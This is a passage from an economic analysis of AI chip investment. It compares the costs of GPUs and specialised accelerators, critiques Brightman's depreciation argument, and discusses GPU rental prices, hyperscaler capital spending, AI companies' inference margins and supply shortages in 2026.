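| Input | Starting value | Value at which the HC1 loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| HC1's running cost per hour | $0.08 | $0.78 |
| Number of HC1 cards | 10,000 | 1,900 |
| Price of a card | $2,000 | $6,300 |
| Years of service | 1 year | 5 months |
| HC1's throughput | 17,000 tokens a second | 7,600 tokens a second |
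| GB200's value after one year | $43,200 | $51,100 |

Electricity hardly affects the comparison. A small change in the GB200's value after a year is the most likely to change the result, and that value depends on the whole GPU market. In October 2026, B200s were reselling for more than their original price. If a GPU keeps its full price for a year, its owner pays only the running cost, about half a cent per million tokens here, and the HC1 can't match that.

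The number of cards is probably the hardest figure in the table to achieve, although it looks safe there. Even 1,900 cards, all running one small model, would produce about 700 trillion tokens a year, or 1,900 tokens a day for each of a billion people.

Whether Ironwood beats a GPU depends on its unit cost, because a TPU lasts about as long as a GPU and can load new models. For a CS-3, the price of fast tokens matters more than their cost. In the earlier example of 24 systems running DeepSeek V4 for 100 users, a million tokens cost $2.40, about five times as much as on a GB300 running a smaller model at a slow speed. Anthropic charged six times the standard price for its fast mode, and a premium of that size would just cover the difference. With 24 users instead of 100, the wafers' tokens cost 21 times as much as the GPU's, which is more than any premium reported so far would cover.

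### What the industry spends and earns

Zeoli puts capital spending by the four largest buyers at $230 billion in 2024, $380 billion in 2025 and $670 billion planned for 2026. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) gives later plans totalling up to $740 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) puts future spending commitments by those four companies and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

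To recover $740 billion with a 10% return, the buyers would need about $170 billion a year after running costs if everything they bought lasted six years, or about $298 billion if it lasted three. The true requirement is lower because buildings last much longer than chips, but investors' returns still depend heavily on how long the chips last.

OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) by July, according to *AI wasn't overhyped* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026). *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026. At those margins, each dollar Anthropic spent on computing for inference brought in $1.61 before the rise and more than $3.33 after it. These figures exclude training costs.

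When AI companies have high margins, less of their revenue reaches chip owners. If OpenAI's margin were also 70%, $100 billion of revenue would pay for only $30 billion of inference computing. Chip owners would have to earn the rest of their return from training and other customers.

*AI Capex Arms Race* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if it bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and got $800 billion.

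### Brightman's calculation

Brightman (2026) argues in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* that AI hardware earns most of its return in about three years. To calculate an H100's yearly profit, he takes its rental income, assuming 60% utilisation, and subtracts running costs, a fifth of the purchase price and an 8% charge on the remaining book value. Tully (2026) reports in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* that Brightman found a profit of $36,000 in the second year (137% of book value) and a loss of $4,400 in the fourth (34%).

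Both percentages imply a purchase price of about $32,500. At that price, the fourth-year loss is consistent with a rent of $1 an hour and running costs of $0.40 an hour. The table uses his method and varies only the rent.

| Rent per hour in year four | Profit after the capital charge |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | −$4,400 |
| $1.70 (one-year contracts, October 2025) | −$700 |
| $2.35 (one-year contracts, March 2026) | $2,700 |
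| $2.95 (late November 2026) | $5,900 |

An H100 rented at $1.83 an hour breaks even in its fourth year. Brightman says in his notes that his figure of less than $1 comes from the spot market in early 2026, and that broader indices were still between $2 and $3 in December 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that most GPUs are rented on contracts of at least six months, and that prices for one-year H100 contracts were rising in early 2026. It also found owners renewing H100 contracts at the rates customers had agreed two or three years earlier. The three-year life is therefore based on a spot price that doesn't represent the wider rental market.

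The second-year profit looks too high as well. Earning it would require a rent of about $8.90 an hour, which is above the peak of nearly $8 that Brightman cites. H100s bought in late 2023 rented for about $3.30 an hour in their second year. Correcting both years makes the H100's earnings less front-loaded than he suggests.

Brightman also estimates that only $215 billion of the $650 billion he expected the four companies to spend in 2026 would add to their capital, while the rest would offset depreciation. His figure is close to what remains after subtracting a third of each of the last three years' spending as depreciation, if 2025's total was about $400 billion. That calculation assumes that buildings also last three years. If 40% of the spending went on buildings that last 20 years, the net addition would be about $360 billion.

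The value that chips lose also differs from the money spent on replacing them. If chips last three years, those bought in 2023 are due for replacement in 2026. The four companies' entire capital spending in 2023 was $175 billion, so if computing gets 30% cheaper each year, replacing that capacity in 2026 would cost at most $60 billion. Replacement would take up a much larger share of spending only after growth slowed.

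Brightman's argument about competition is stronger. He writes that no large technology company can risk falling behind in AI, so each keeps buying, and the industry may end up with plenty of computing and poor returns, as telecoms companies did with fibre in the late 1990s. For the industry to avoid this, demand has to grow faster than hardware becomes obsolete, prices have to cover the full cost of computing, power has to become easier to get, and competition has to ease. In April he thought customers were paying less than the full cost. The margins that Nishball and colleagues reported a month later suggest otherwise for Anthropic's inference.

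Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates prices for long GPU rental contracts, which offer evidence of what traders expect. These prices imply that an H100's rent three to five years ahead is 47% of the one-month price. That is a fall of about 17% a year, close to the 18% at which A100 rents have fallen so far. The implied rent is 31% of the one-month price for the newer B200, a fall of about 25% a year, and 74% for the A100, a fall of only 7% a year. These are analysts' estimates, and nobody has to trade at them, but they don't fit a sudden end to a GPU's earning life after three years.

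Ornn also calculates that a fully used A100 produces a million gpt-oss-120b output tokens for $0.12, compared with $0.27 for an H100 and $0.15 for a B200. The ranking is uncertain because the calculation combines tests from different software setups and Ornn runs a market in computing power. Still, the figures suggest that a cheap old chip can compete on a model that suits it.

MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes the head of one GPU cloud, who says that people who expected owners to throw GPUs out after five years were "completely wrong". The article takes the more cautious view that the outcome depends on whether customers keep finding valuable uses for old GPUs, such as coding agents in 2026.

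### Better margins for some, lower rents for others

Cheaper inference helps whoever buys the new hardware first. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by two-thirds in November 2025, but Nishball and colleagues think its margin still rose, partly because it was replacing H100-generation GPUs with Blackwells.

Once competitors have the same hardware, lower costs turn into lower prices, and the owners of older GPUs lose income. An H100 that rents for $2.35 an hour and costs $0.40 to run brings in $1.95. If the rent halves, it brings in $0.775, which is 60% less. The general rule is

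> fall in net income = fall in rent × rent ÷ (rent − running cost)

where both falls are percentages. Low-priced chips suffer most, because running costs take up more of their rent.

| GPU | Rent per hour | Running cost | Net income now | If rent halves | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.02 | $0.40 | $0.62 | $0.11 | 82% |
| H100 | $2.35 | $0.40 | $1.95 | $0.775 | 60% |
| B200 | $9.52 | $0.55 | $8.97 | $4.21 | 53% |

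At 70% utilisation, the H100's yearly net income drops from about $12,000 to $4,750. That is less than the $9,184 a year a buyer needs to repay $40,000 over six years at 10% interest.

At the prices Nishball and colleagues expected in May, an operator could rent out a Rubin GPU for $4.92 an hour on a five-year contract and earn about 15.6% a year. At that rent, 8-bit arithmetic costs 60% less than it did on a GB300 under a contract of the same length. Rubin owners can charge more than that while the chips are scarce, but once they are plentiful, GB300 owners may have to cut their rents by more than half.

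Some rents have already come down. In November SpaceX, which rents out large numbers of Nvidia GPUs, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price at the time.

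SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that only small deployments were getting cheaper and that the company's average GPU rental price was rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but rents for the B200 and H200 did rise again that week.

The H100's rental price has fallen relative to those of newer chips. In early September it rented for 49% as much as a B200. By November 28, according to EconoTimes, it rented for $2.95 an hour, or 31% as much as a B200. If the two sets of prices are comparable, the shortage of new GPUs is no longer raising the H100's rental price along with theirs.

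Companies that rent GPUs to sell tokens face a different problem when rents rise and token prices fall. Between late August and late November, B200 rents rose 48%, while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 per million to $0.75. A company paying the new rent and selling at the new token price would need 2.9 times as many tokens from each GPU to keep its margin. In May, before this fall, Nishball and colleagues wrote that AI agents had permanently raised the price of a token.

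### Whether demand can keep up

The usual answer to concerns about falling prices is the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, by the venture capital firm Wing, finds that the price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, yet suppliers at every level had record revenue in 2026.

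When Anthropic's average price fell by 49%, its customers had to use 95% more tokens for total spending to stay level. Ramp, which manages spending for tens of thousands of American businesses, found that their spending on tokens rose 42% in July but only 1.5% in August and September combined and 1.65% in October. In the week to November 15, spending was 12% higher than a month earlier, because usage had grown 27% while prices fell 11%.

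Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* observes that companies that switch to cheaper models spend the savings on more tokens, so usage grows even if budgets stay flat. That is good for users, but chip owners earn no extra money when budgets are flat.

Growth in usage also helps an old GPU less than a new one. An H100 produces about as many tokens an hour as it did before, so when the token price halves, the most a customer can afford to pay for that hour halves too. More demand raises the H100's rent only if suppliers can't add enough new capacity.

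Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, cites a JPMorgan forecast that chipmakers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. If a typical 2027 chip produces twice as many tokens as a 2026 one, the industry will add 2.9 times as much capacity in 2027 as in 2026. Bank of America expected in April that demand would exceed supply through 2029, according to Tunguz (2026). By November, a senior trader at Goldman Sachs considered oversupply the biggest medium-term risk.

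### Shortages of memory, packaging and power

Shortages could slow this growth and protect rents for longer. In May, Nishball and colleagues expected demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre production to exceed its capacity in the second half of 2026, and memory factories were already more than 90% full. The International Energy Agency lists packaging (the step that joins a GPU to its HBM), memory, power equipment and grid connections among the limits on data-centre growth, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026).

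A memory shortage favours GPUs that are already installed. SemiAnalysis reports that early in 2026, server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some operators delayed or dropped their plans. That kept new GPUs off the market and raised the rental prices of old ones. Buyers who went ahead paid more for their hardware, so the shortage can raise the return on a 2023 GPU and lower it on a 2026 one.

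A power shortage helps old GPUs less. Brightman reports that a new grid connection can take five to seven years, which limits new data centres. But in data centres that are already full, the shortage pushes owners to replace old GPUs, as in the earlier H100 example, so the industry's total capacity keeps growing.

Groq's chip, the CS-3 and the HC1 avoid some of these limits because they need no HBM, while Jalapeño depends on the same supplies as GPUs. A chip that avoids the scarce parts is easiest to justify during a shortage, but it also adds capacity, which helps end it.

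Hardwired chips could reduce the returns on old GPUs the most, because they suit the small, open models that old GPUs can still run cheaply. On the earlier estimates, an H100 running Llama 3.1 8B costs 0.93 cents per million tokens for power and space alone. A $2,000 HC1 card costs about 0.7 cents, including its purchase price. If the HC1 cost less than about $2,700, an H100 owner would lose this work even if the GPU had been free. With perfect software, the owner could win it back.
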